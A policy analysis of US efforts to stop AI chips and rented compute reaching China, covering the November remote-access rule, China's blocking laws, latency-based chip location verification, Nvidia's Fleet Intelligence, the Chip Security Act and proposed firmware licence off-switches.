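The violation is hard to find because BIS has no independent way to see from outside that an operator has given an existing cluster to a new customer. A smuggled server leaves customs forms and freight bills behind, and sometimes an empty space in a data centre. The evidence of a change of customer is a contract, some invoices and the access logs, all of which the operator holds. BIS could learn of the change from an employee, a competitor, a bank or the customer's own public statements. It could also ask the operator, and threaten to stop the next shipment if the answer is unsatisfactory.

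For operators that were already serving Chinese companies, the 90 days to obtain a licence run out on 17 February 2027. The provision applies to a "significant" volume of compute but does not define the word, though the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is the obvious guess. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition from which the licence would release the operator. Under the provision, a data centre that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS can impose those restrictions without winning a case in any court, including a Malaysian one.

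### What gives the rule force abroad

The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad because their production uses American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from Taiwan remains subject to American export law even after it is built into a server in a third country. This rule is the legal basis for giving orders to a Malaysian data centre, but few operators would follow those orders if they could ignore them without penalty.

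The operator mainly risks losing future supply. If it wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, it has to satisfy a seller who would be taking a legal risk by supplying it. The seller can refuse to ship without help from a Malaysian official, inspector or judge. In effect, BIS is using its control over future sales to influence how the operator uses the chips it has already bought. The method depends on there being a future sale to block, and on the operator having no other source of comparable chips.

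Restricting servicing is a second way to apply pressure, which BIS has so far not used. American export rules forbid people to use or service an item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS, in its guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies, allowed bona fide data-centre operators to continue using and servicing their chips "until further notice". This was sensible, since cutting off repairs to a shared data centre would harm lawful customers along with the Chinese ones. It also means that an operator that already has its chips installed does not face an immediate breakdown if it comes into conflict with the US government.

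Lenders may have a quicker influence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists data centre financiers among those whose existing and future customer relationships the rule may affect. A bank that has lent against several hundred million dollars' worth of chips has good reason to ask who is renting them, even if the local authorities oppose American law.

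BIS has also given host governments that want chips for local data centres a reason to help American investigators. When it decides on licences for Malaysia and the four other countries it has singled out as diversion risks, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need these five-country licences if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties, the product, the quantity and its TPP, so BIS will have a running record of a large part of the region's new capacity. The political drawback is that an American cloud company in Malaysia can expand while its local competitor waits for a licence, and the competitor will probably complain to its own government that the security rule looks like protectionism.

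BIS has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting where governments "tolerate evasion". It could also lower a country's status in the export-control system or temporarily ban exports to the people involved. These threats matter to a country that sells a lot to the United States and wants more chips. But carrying them out would have drawbacks for the United States too, because Malaysia and Singapore are important to its electronics supply, and data centres that lose access to Nvidia could turn to Huawei.

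The same threats have much less force against China, because buyers there mostly lack the permission that would be taken away. A&O Shearman notes that BIS already refuses licences by default for China and the other embargoed countries, except for some lower-performance chips that it reviews case by case.

Nobody can yet say how much rented computing power the rule has removed from Chinese companies, and the February deadline will be the first real test. The early effects are on paperwork and on companies that were hardly the rule's main target. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) expects immediate disruption for some chip designers in Israel and other countries outside the favoured groups, because a separate part of the rule restricts who can have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to serve the companies blacklisted alongside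 Megaspeed, but that order follows from the blacklist, not from this rule.

### The dispute over authority

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. For example, a customer in Beijing who rents a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the results of a calculation, while the chip stays in Malaysia.

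BIS seemed to accept that changing this would take a new law, since it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access through cloud services. The bill passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale takes the agency's earlier support for the bill as a sign that BIS's authority under the existing law is doubtful.

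The best reply for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is that the November rule regulates the use of chips, not the sale of cloud services. The 2018 Act lets BIS control changes of use within a foreign country, and export rules have long restricted sales of ordinary goods for use in missiles or nuclear weapons. BIS therefore calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

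That reply is fairly strong for a chip exported after 19 November 2026 to an operator who received the required warning. It is much weaker for a chip that arrived in 2024, when the published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export. National Law Review makes light of the claim that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023 without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

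A court may take a long time to settle the question. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, so a clear test might come only when BIS penalises an operator that contests the penalty in court. Few operators would want to do that, since BIS could refuse them licences during the case. The legal doubts therefore give companies more protection against large fines for past conduct than against losing their supply of chips.

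The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be unenthusiastic about the rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules, and WilmerHale reads the phrase as evidence of a split within the government. BIS still has to process the licences and find the violations.

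### China's blocking laws

A blocking law forbids people to obey certain laws of another state. China's commerce ministry issued its first blocking rules in January 2021. They cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company affected by such a measure must report it, and the ministry can then order people not to comply. Anyone who loses money because another party complied anyway can sue that party in a Chinese court. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 adds a broader ban on carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations.

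The ministry's 2021 rules address foreign interference in business between China and a third country, so they fit the American rule on rentals better than the original ban on chip sales. The United States interferes in such business when it tells a Malaysian data centre to turn away a Chinese customer. Refusing to sell a chip to a buyer in Shanghai concerns only trade between the United States and China.

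In April 2026 China's government added Decrees 834 and 835. Together they restrict the gathering of information about supply chains in China and allow for orders not to carry out foreign measures. The restrictions on information could matter more for compute than the orders. Suppose a server maker asks a Malaysian data centre who ultimately owns one of its customers. The data centre asks the customer, whose ownership records are in Beijing, and the customer replies that Chinese law does not allow it to hand them over. The data centre is then "unable to provide" the information, which the American rule counts as a warning sign of a violation, even though Chinese law required the customer to withhold it.

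In that example the Chinese company loses the rental, so strictly applying the decrees in third countries would hurt the companies they are supposed to protect. Inside China, however, an auditor or researcher who tries to trace Nvidia servers through Chinese distributors can break the law by doing so, and the chips' owner can refuse to answer without losing anything.

China issued its first blocking order in May 2026, against American oil sanctions. It does not appear to have used such an order against a chip control, though it has come close to threatening one. In May 2025, after the American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the measure might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. On 17 November 2026, China threatened countermeasures in response to the remote-access rule, The Straits Times reported.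 The Business Times reported that Xi Jinping was weighing his response before a summit with Donald Trump.

China has practical reasons to hold back from issuing a blocking order. Such an order requires people to ignore a foreign law, but it cannot make Nvidia deliver a chip or TSMC produce one. A Chinese court would also struggle to collect damages from a Malaysian operator with no property in China. The order would mainly burden companies with offices and staff in China, some of which the government would like to keep there.

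Retaliation in another market has worked better. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, to stop evasion through subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals essential to motors and electronics. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China suspended the new rare-earth controls. The two countries were negotiating other disputes too, so suspending the ownership rule may not have been what secured the deal. Still, the rule went out of use within six weeks, and no Chinese court had to be involved.

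### Inspections by invitation

BIS wants to check that Chinese buyers of legal American exports exist and are using the goods as declared. To do this, an American official visits the buyer's premises to carry out an end-use check. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the Chinese commerce ministry has to agree to each visit, and its officials arrange and attend it. The ministry can therefore prevent a check without refusing it, by not scheduling it.

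This had become a serious problem by 2022, after checks in China largely stopped during the pandemic. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced the first broad controls on AI chips, BIS adopted a policy that set deadlines for these checks. If a host government prevented a requested check for 60 days, BIS would begin putting the company on its Unverified List. Companies on that list lose access to licence exceptions, and their suppliers have to collect extra declarations. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the much harsher Entity List.

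The policy made Chinese companies bear the consequences of the ministry's delays, which gave them a strong reason to complain to the ministry. It produced results quickly. In December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks with the ministry's cooperation, and another 27 in August 2023. But BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had continued to prevent checks. By then the United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia, so the companies had little legal trade left to protect.

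This is good evidence that an enforcer can get inspectors into an unwilling state when local businesses need something from the enforcer, but weak evidence that the same method would control compute. The inspectors visited companies that had been named in advance and wanted to pass, at a time the host had agreed to. A smuggled server has no declared Chinese buyer for BIS to visit, and a university that bought its chips from a broker would be unlikely to invite an official to see them. Even a successful visit would not reveal what the machines had computed the week before, or for whom.

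The threat also loses force once BIS has put a company on the Entity List, because BIS has then used its main penalty and the company has less reason than before to let anyone in. The policy is therefore most useful with companies that still have legal imports to protect. That would include Chinese buyers of H200s under the case-by-case policy of January 2026, but not the owners of hidden data centres.

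### A data-centre company under both laws

Consider a Malaysian operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,000 of them to a Chinese technology group. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract brings in about $70 million a year:

4,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $70 million

The operator can apply for a licence, cut the contract to 757 chips, or carry on as before. If it cuts the contract, it has to find new customers for 3,243 chips. If those chips sit idle for six months, it takes a one-time loss of about $28 million. If it carries on, it keeps the $70 million a year but risks losing access to new American chips.

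Which is worse for the operator depends on its plans for growth. An operator that intends to buy another 10,000 H100s would expect to rent them out for about $175 million a year, before costs, so it makes little sense to give up that expansion to keep one customer. An operator with no plans to expand can run its existing chips for several more years. It could still face American fines, which in administrative cases can reach twice the value of the transaction, but these are difficult to collect if the company has no assets in the United States or with a bank that fears American penalties. The American threat is therefore strongest just before an operator places a big order and weakest just after the order arrives.

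China's power over this operator depends on where the operator has property and staff. If it has neither in China, it could lose its Chinese customers, most of whom it would be turning away anyway, and perhaps a lawsuit whose judgment it can ignore. If it belongs to a Chinese group, or also runs data centres in Shanghai, officials can withdraw permits, courts can seize assets, and managers may be unable to leave the country. Those penalties can come within days, while the loss of future chip deliveries hurts over years, so such a company will probably obey Beijing first if it has to choose openly.

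Most companies will try to avoid choosing openly between the two states' rules. They can let a contract expire, raise the price, or say that they have run out of capacity. European companies did much the same when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018. Most large European investors left Iran, although an EU blocking law forbade them to comply with the sanctions. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group then earned about half of its turnover in the United States, cancelled Bank Melli Iran's phone and internet contracts. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a company could end such a contract without giving a reason. If the evidence suggested that the company was obeying American sanctions, however, it would have to prove that it was not, and judges had to consider whether forcing it to continue would cause it disproportionate losses.

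The EU blocking statute made companies more careful about what they wrote in their letters but did little to keep them in Iran. China's blocking law could work better, because China is more willing to punish companies and many of them earn a lot there. But a Malaysian operator with no Chinese assets is safer than Telekom Deutschland, which was breaking the law of its home market.

China has far more leverage than the United States over a data centre inside China. The operator depends on Chinese permits and electricity, it already cannot legally buy the best American chips, and Chinese authorities can forbid it to answer the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Washington's remaining influence is over spare parts, software and the price of smuggled servers.

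In third countries, the American advantage lasts only while operators cannot buy chips elsewhere. If Huawei can sell a Malaysian data centre enough Ascend chips at a reasonable price, a threat to withhold Nvidia chips becomes much weaker. This helps explain the American guidance of May 2025 against using Ascend chips, which angered the Chinese commerce ministry. The guidance discourages operators from buying the one product that would let them ignore the November rule.

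## Can a chip's location be checked without its owner's cooperation?

US rules on selling and renting chips depend on operators telling the truth about where their chips are. Location verification would replace part of that trust with a measurement, usually of how quickly a chip responds to a message from a known location. An owner cannot make a distant chip respond as quickly as a nearby one, but can stop it from responding at all. The method therefore needs at least a little cooperation, and much of the policy dispute is about how to get it.

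Satellite navigation would not solve the problem of checking a chip's location without its owner's cooperation. GPS signals often fail to get through data centre walls, and an owner can feed the receiver false ones (Mulligan, 2025, *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

### How the timing works

The enforcer, or a company acting for it, runs landmark servers at known, trusted locations. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The landmark uses the matching public key to confirm that this particular chip replied, and it records how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot replay an old reply.

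No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre.

Suppose that a chip should be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a challenge and its reply would have to cover 4,000 km:

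4,000 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 20 milliseconds

At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same trip takes about 13 milliseconds. If a valid reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away by fibre, or 750 km at the vacuum speed. It cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. The vacuum speed is safer to use because a smuggler could set up radio links that are faster than fibre.

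The checker should also subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, even though this makes the estimate of an honest owner's location less precise. Suppose it allows 15 milliseconds for signing, but a smuggler in Hainan finds a way to make the chip sign in 5. Over a very fast link, the reply would arrive after about 18 milliseconds. The checker would subtract 15 and conclude from the remaining 3 or so that the chip was within 500 km of Singapore.

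The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of making location checks compulsory, puts their accuracy at about 80 km (50 miles). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore, whose centres are about 25 km apart. Chips near the Chinese border are harder to check. Hanoi is about 140 km from the border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam.

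The equipment is cheap by the industry's standards. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. That total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, would buy between 9 and 44 of the H100 servers in the Earthmade order. Updating the chips' firmware, their built-in low-level software, might cost less than a million dollars. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented Google servers as landmarks, but the chips' owner was willing, and a smuggler's chips would be a much harder test.

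### What an owner can change

A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot send it before the chip has signed the challenge. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that cheating can therefore only widen the area where the chip could be. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds could have come through fibre from anywhere on Earth, since no place is more than about 20,000 km from the landmark. So a smuggler can use delays to hide that a chip is in Shenzhen, but not to fake proof that it is in Malaysia.

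A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, though, because networks are often slow for innocent reasons. Traffic between two neighbouring countries can detour through a third, and a busy data centre may answer late. The landmark can filter out much of this delay by repeating the challenge and keeping only the fastest reply. One valid answer within 5 milliseconds is enough to show that the chip is near the landmark, however many slow ones came before it. If a chip never answers quickly over several weeks, somebody should visit the site.

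All this assumes that the secret key has never left the chip. Anyone who copied the key could put it in a small computer in Singapore, which would give fast, valid replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip itself, where it is tiny and difficult to remove. Someone with highly specialised tools might still extract it, but if every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat that work for each one, which is a serious obstacle with thousands of chips. A software flaw that leaked keys would be far more dangerous, because a smuggler could use it on a whole warehouse of chips.

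The landmarks also need protection, because the timings would look correct if a hostile operator secretly moved a landmark next to the diverted chips. An enforcer that distrusts the host state would do better to put its landmarks across the border, for example by using a server in Singapore to check chips in Johor.

Even a perfectly accurate location check would not reveal who is using the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the American bill on tracking, notes that a chip in a Singapore server could be part of Google's cloud or under the control of a Chinese shell company. Location checks can therefore help detect smuggling but do little to enforce the November rule's restrictions on rentals.

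### When no reply comes

The method's greatest weakness is that a smuggler can disconnect the chip. A cluster in China can train a model without any link to the outside world. Seen from Singapore, a diverted chip that has been disconnected looks the same as a broken one, or as a working one whose owner has refused to take part, perhaps on the host government's orders.

Faults are common enough to hide the removal of a few chips. If 1% of an operator's 10,000 chips are off for repair at any time, 100 chips fail to respond to location checks on an ordinary day, and the loss of one eight-chip server is hard to notice. Chips also have to be unplugged when they move legally. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. Any servers that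 Megaspeed had there would have stopped responding for a while, even if they all went to another lawful site.

These cases can be told apart mostly by waiting. A repaired chip comes back, and a relocated one responds from its new address. An enforcer could set a deadline of, say, 30 days, after which the operator would have to produce the chip or explain its absence. A smuggler would still have a month's head start, but the authorities would have a list of serial numbers and an operator to question. In the Earthmade case, about two years passed between the alleged shipments and the charges.

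The deadline works only if someone can act when it passes. In Malaysia, the authorities could send an inspector to have the chips that had not responded sign a challenge on site, without a network connection. Non-working replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case would fail this test because they have no key to sign with. In China, the commerce ministry can decline to schedule the visit, and if it told every operator to block the landmarks, a missing response would no longer distinguish one operator from another.

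Some lawful data centres are air-gapped, or kept off outside networks by their owners for security. They need another way to comply, such as inspections, but smugglers would have good reason to claim the same need. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the American bill would require only "periodic" inspections, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. She says she has no legal background, but the case of the H100s kept in Malaysia for a possible Nvidia visit supports her objection.

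### From an optional service to a condition of supply

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. A small program on each server collects data on power use, temperature and faults, and sends it to a website where the operator can see all its chips. The program can read this data but cannot change how a chip works. A company official said the software could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World.

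An optional location check mostly covers owners with nothing to hide. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concludes that the software is unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators can decline to install it. They can also uninstall it. Honest operators have reasons to keep it, such as early warning of failing chips. Knowing where these operators' chips are helps an enforcer a little, because it can spend its time on the others.

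The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA's technical account of that release, each supported chip produces signed evidence of its identity and software, a form of attestation, once a day or on request. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s that Hao Global admitted smuggling, but without attestation. The account describes no timing check against landmarks. The service lets operators view their chips by groups "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location", but if the location is only what the operator entered, it is weak evidence against that operator.

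In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates a broader requirement to 30 November. All neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can show BIS what chips they have and where. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

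Like the American rule on rentals, the requirement most strongly influences operators that want more chips. A shell company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear has little reason to comply, and it could also avoid the requirement by posing as a factory or a university instead of a neocloud. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for operators that fail to comply, though Nvidia says it will also inspect sites after delivery.

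Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025, and Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 are in countries where smuggling is a concern. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company "counted every one" of its chips in Megaspeed's deployments, but about 50,000 of the imported chips are unaccounted for in public figures. If Fleet Intelligence covered those chips, signed replies from known places could show how many were still in Southeast Asia.

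### Trackers hidden in shipments

A hidden tracker does not need the recipient's cooperation, because the recipient does not know about it. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers they thought were likely to go to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers.

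A landmark gets its answer from the chip itself, but a tracker reports only its own location. A smuggler who finds the tracker can leave it in a warehouse or put it on a lorry to another country. If the tracker is in the box, repacking the servers is enough to separate it from them. A tracker also needs a battery and a radio signal, so it is much more useful during shipping than inside a data centre a year later.

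Hidden trackers therefore suit criminal investigations of particular shipments. They can lead agents to a freight company or warehouse missing from the paperwork, and give prosecutors evidence of the route. They would be a poor way to monitor every exported chip, because smugglers would learn to search for them and customers would have reason to distrust every box from an American supplier. Nvidia has tried to distance itself from the practice, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

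### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in the House six days later. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

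A revised July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* extended the deadline to a year and gave companies several ways to comply. They could use landmark servers, or regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site. An American company that runs the chips itself could certify that all of them are accounted for. The department could also accept other methods that establish a chip's location "with significant confidence". This flexibility solves the problem of air-gapped data centres, but it also lets a company choose a method that is easier to fool.

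The July draft required an exporter to report a chip only if it had "credible information" that someone had moved it, diverted it or tampered with it. A chip that stopped responding might not have met that standard. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). That version, which Rehman quotes, calls for a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This is a major improvement because the exporter would have to report a chip that stops responding without explanation.

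The July draft also says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would limit where it works. The clause prevents the department from citing this Act as a reason to require such a mechanism, but leaves any other powers it has unchanged. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" these devices.

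Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill along those lines early in 2027. The article also cites a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, which found that landmark checks were the most effective and cheapest method but gave warning only after a chip had been diverted.

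Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the Act in the annual defence bill, and his was the last approval it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources say the Act's text had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not as of 4 December.

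If the bill passes in December 2026, on the committee's timetable, the first checks need not be compulsory until December 2027. If the department wants stronger mechanisms, they might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030. The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already in a data centre abroad could stay outside the system until it moves or changes hands. Smugglers are unlikely to declare such a move or transfer.

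### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. He says that they never put this in writing, but Nvidia had already said publicly that it could build a system to report location, and it now requires some customers to use one. The association has a stronger case for calling the method untested, because nobody has shown that it works on a large scale against owners who want to defeat it.

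The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that a mechanism for locating chips could have flaws that let hackers locate them too, including chips in American government and military systems. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the design the following year, and hardly anyone used the chip.

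The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker for timing checks than for kill switches. The Clipper chip gave outsiders access to private messages. In a timing check, the chip only signs a random number for a landmark, whose operator learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about its work. Nvidia has also published the code of its monitoring program, so customers can look for hidden functions, although Nvidia still controls the cloud service that receives the data. Timing checks should also use little computing power, given that Nvidia already runs signed checks on its newer chips every day.

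The objection is stronger when applied to the records. The Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a list of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That list would help investigators, but also a foreign spy service or a saboteur, because it would show where other countries' AI infrastructure is. A host government could reasonably ask who may see the list and how Washington would protect it.

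In the summer of 2025, before location tracking was compulsory, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to discuss security risks in the H20, the weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that their statement referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system. At the time, the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction, and Fleet Intelligence would not be announced for months. The proposal alone therefore gave Beijing an argument against American chips, and a technical assurance from Nvidia was unlikely to settle the matter.

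Losing Chinese buyers' trust would cost Nvidia some sales. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, Eastland reports. The US government might mind less, since it is trying to limit what China can buy. Distrust in places like Malaysia and Indonesia would matter more, because operators there could buy from Huawei instead. There is little evidence yet about how they will react. Nvidia's 100,000 monitored chips suggest that many customers accept some monitoring, though many probably signed up for the maintenance data.

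Supporters of the bill reply that without tracking, sellers would often refuse to sell at all. Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the November rule, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator there might well prefer chips with a location check to no chips. But Washington is not obliged to relax its licensing in return, and the July draft says only that tracking may lead to easier and larger shipments. A host government could ask for more, such as a share of the results from the location checks. Malaysia already wants its data centres to report chip imports, and signed replies would help it verify those reports.

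## Can a chip be made to stop working when its owner defies the rules?

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working wherever it is. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop computing when their owner breaks the rules. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include licences that a chip needs to run.

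Nobody appears to have tried a shutdown mechanism on AI chips against an unwilling owner. Sharma knew of no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation when writing the newspaper column *'Kill switch'* in November 2026. The evidence therefore consists mostly of designs and their inventors' estimates. James Petrie, the chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed designs.

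### Why a stop command is not enough

If a chip shuts down only when it receives a signed command from the enforcer, an owner who expects the command can block it and keep the chip running until it breaks. The owner can unplug the network cable, or filter out the command and let all other traffic through.

The alternative is a chip that runs for a limited time and then needs new permission. If the owner disconnects it, it can't receive renewals and will stop working when its current permission expires. To shut it down, the enforcer only has to stop signing renewals, which doesn't require reaching the chip or knowing where it is. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

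Letting a licence expire stops a chip more slowly than a shutdown command would, and the enforcer still has to know whom to refuse. A smuggler who lies convincingly on the application will get a licence. The enforcer could make this harder by renewing a licence only after the chip has passed a timing check from a nearby landmark.

### Licences in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest version, an offline licence. This is a small file that specifies which chip it is for, how much that chip may run, and the licence's serial number. A regulator signs it with a secret key. Petrie would let the chipmaker distribute licences but not approve them, because a company may hesitate to turn away its own customers.

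When the chip starts up, its firmware checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the serial number on the licence. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, so the owner can't use one licence twice. The firmware then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down with each tick of the chip's clock. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ ticks, which an H100 running at 1.7 billion ticks a second would use up in a little under a week. When the meter reaches zero, the chip checks for another licence and stops computing if there is none.

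Chips don't need a permanent network link to receive licences. The owner of an air-gapped data centre can email the regulator a list of chips from another computer and carry the licences in by hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. It shows that licensing works with customers who want to stay on good terms with the seller.

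In April 2024, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, that a sturdier version would take six, and that it could be released within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the main features required, since it starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed and can reject older versions. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

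Memory may be one obstacle. The chip has to record used licences somewhere the owner cannot alter, and Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of that kind. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days. The chip could avoid this limit by sending the regulator a new random number each time, as in a location check, so that an old licence no longer matches.

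Random numbers would also make it harder to hoard licences. Without them, an owner who has saved six monthly licences can keep running its chips for half a year after the regulator stops signing new ones. For this simpler design, Petrie proposes making chips prove, through attestation, that they have used their old licences before they get more.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

An attacker who gets past one check in firmware unlocks the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without permission, the operation stops and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

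Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to whoever authorises use, which could be a national regulator or several countries under an agreement. The authoriser signs the number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. The chip holds no secret key for this purpose, so a thief cannot extract one.

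The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner whom the authoriser has refused cannot restart the chips after a power cut. The same is true of an honest owner whose network failed along with the power.

This design exists only on paper and would have to be built into new chips, which Petrie expected, in an earlier paper, to take two to four years. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once engineers add the defences that payment cards and similar devices have needed.

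### A second processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A "guarantee processor" is sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip and sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data going in and out, so it can apply more detailed rules than "run" or "stop". It might add up the computation that went into a model and block any step that would take the total over a limit. It could also restrict how many chips work together, or require a licence only for large training runs.

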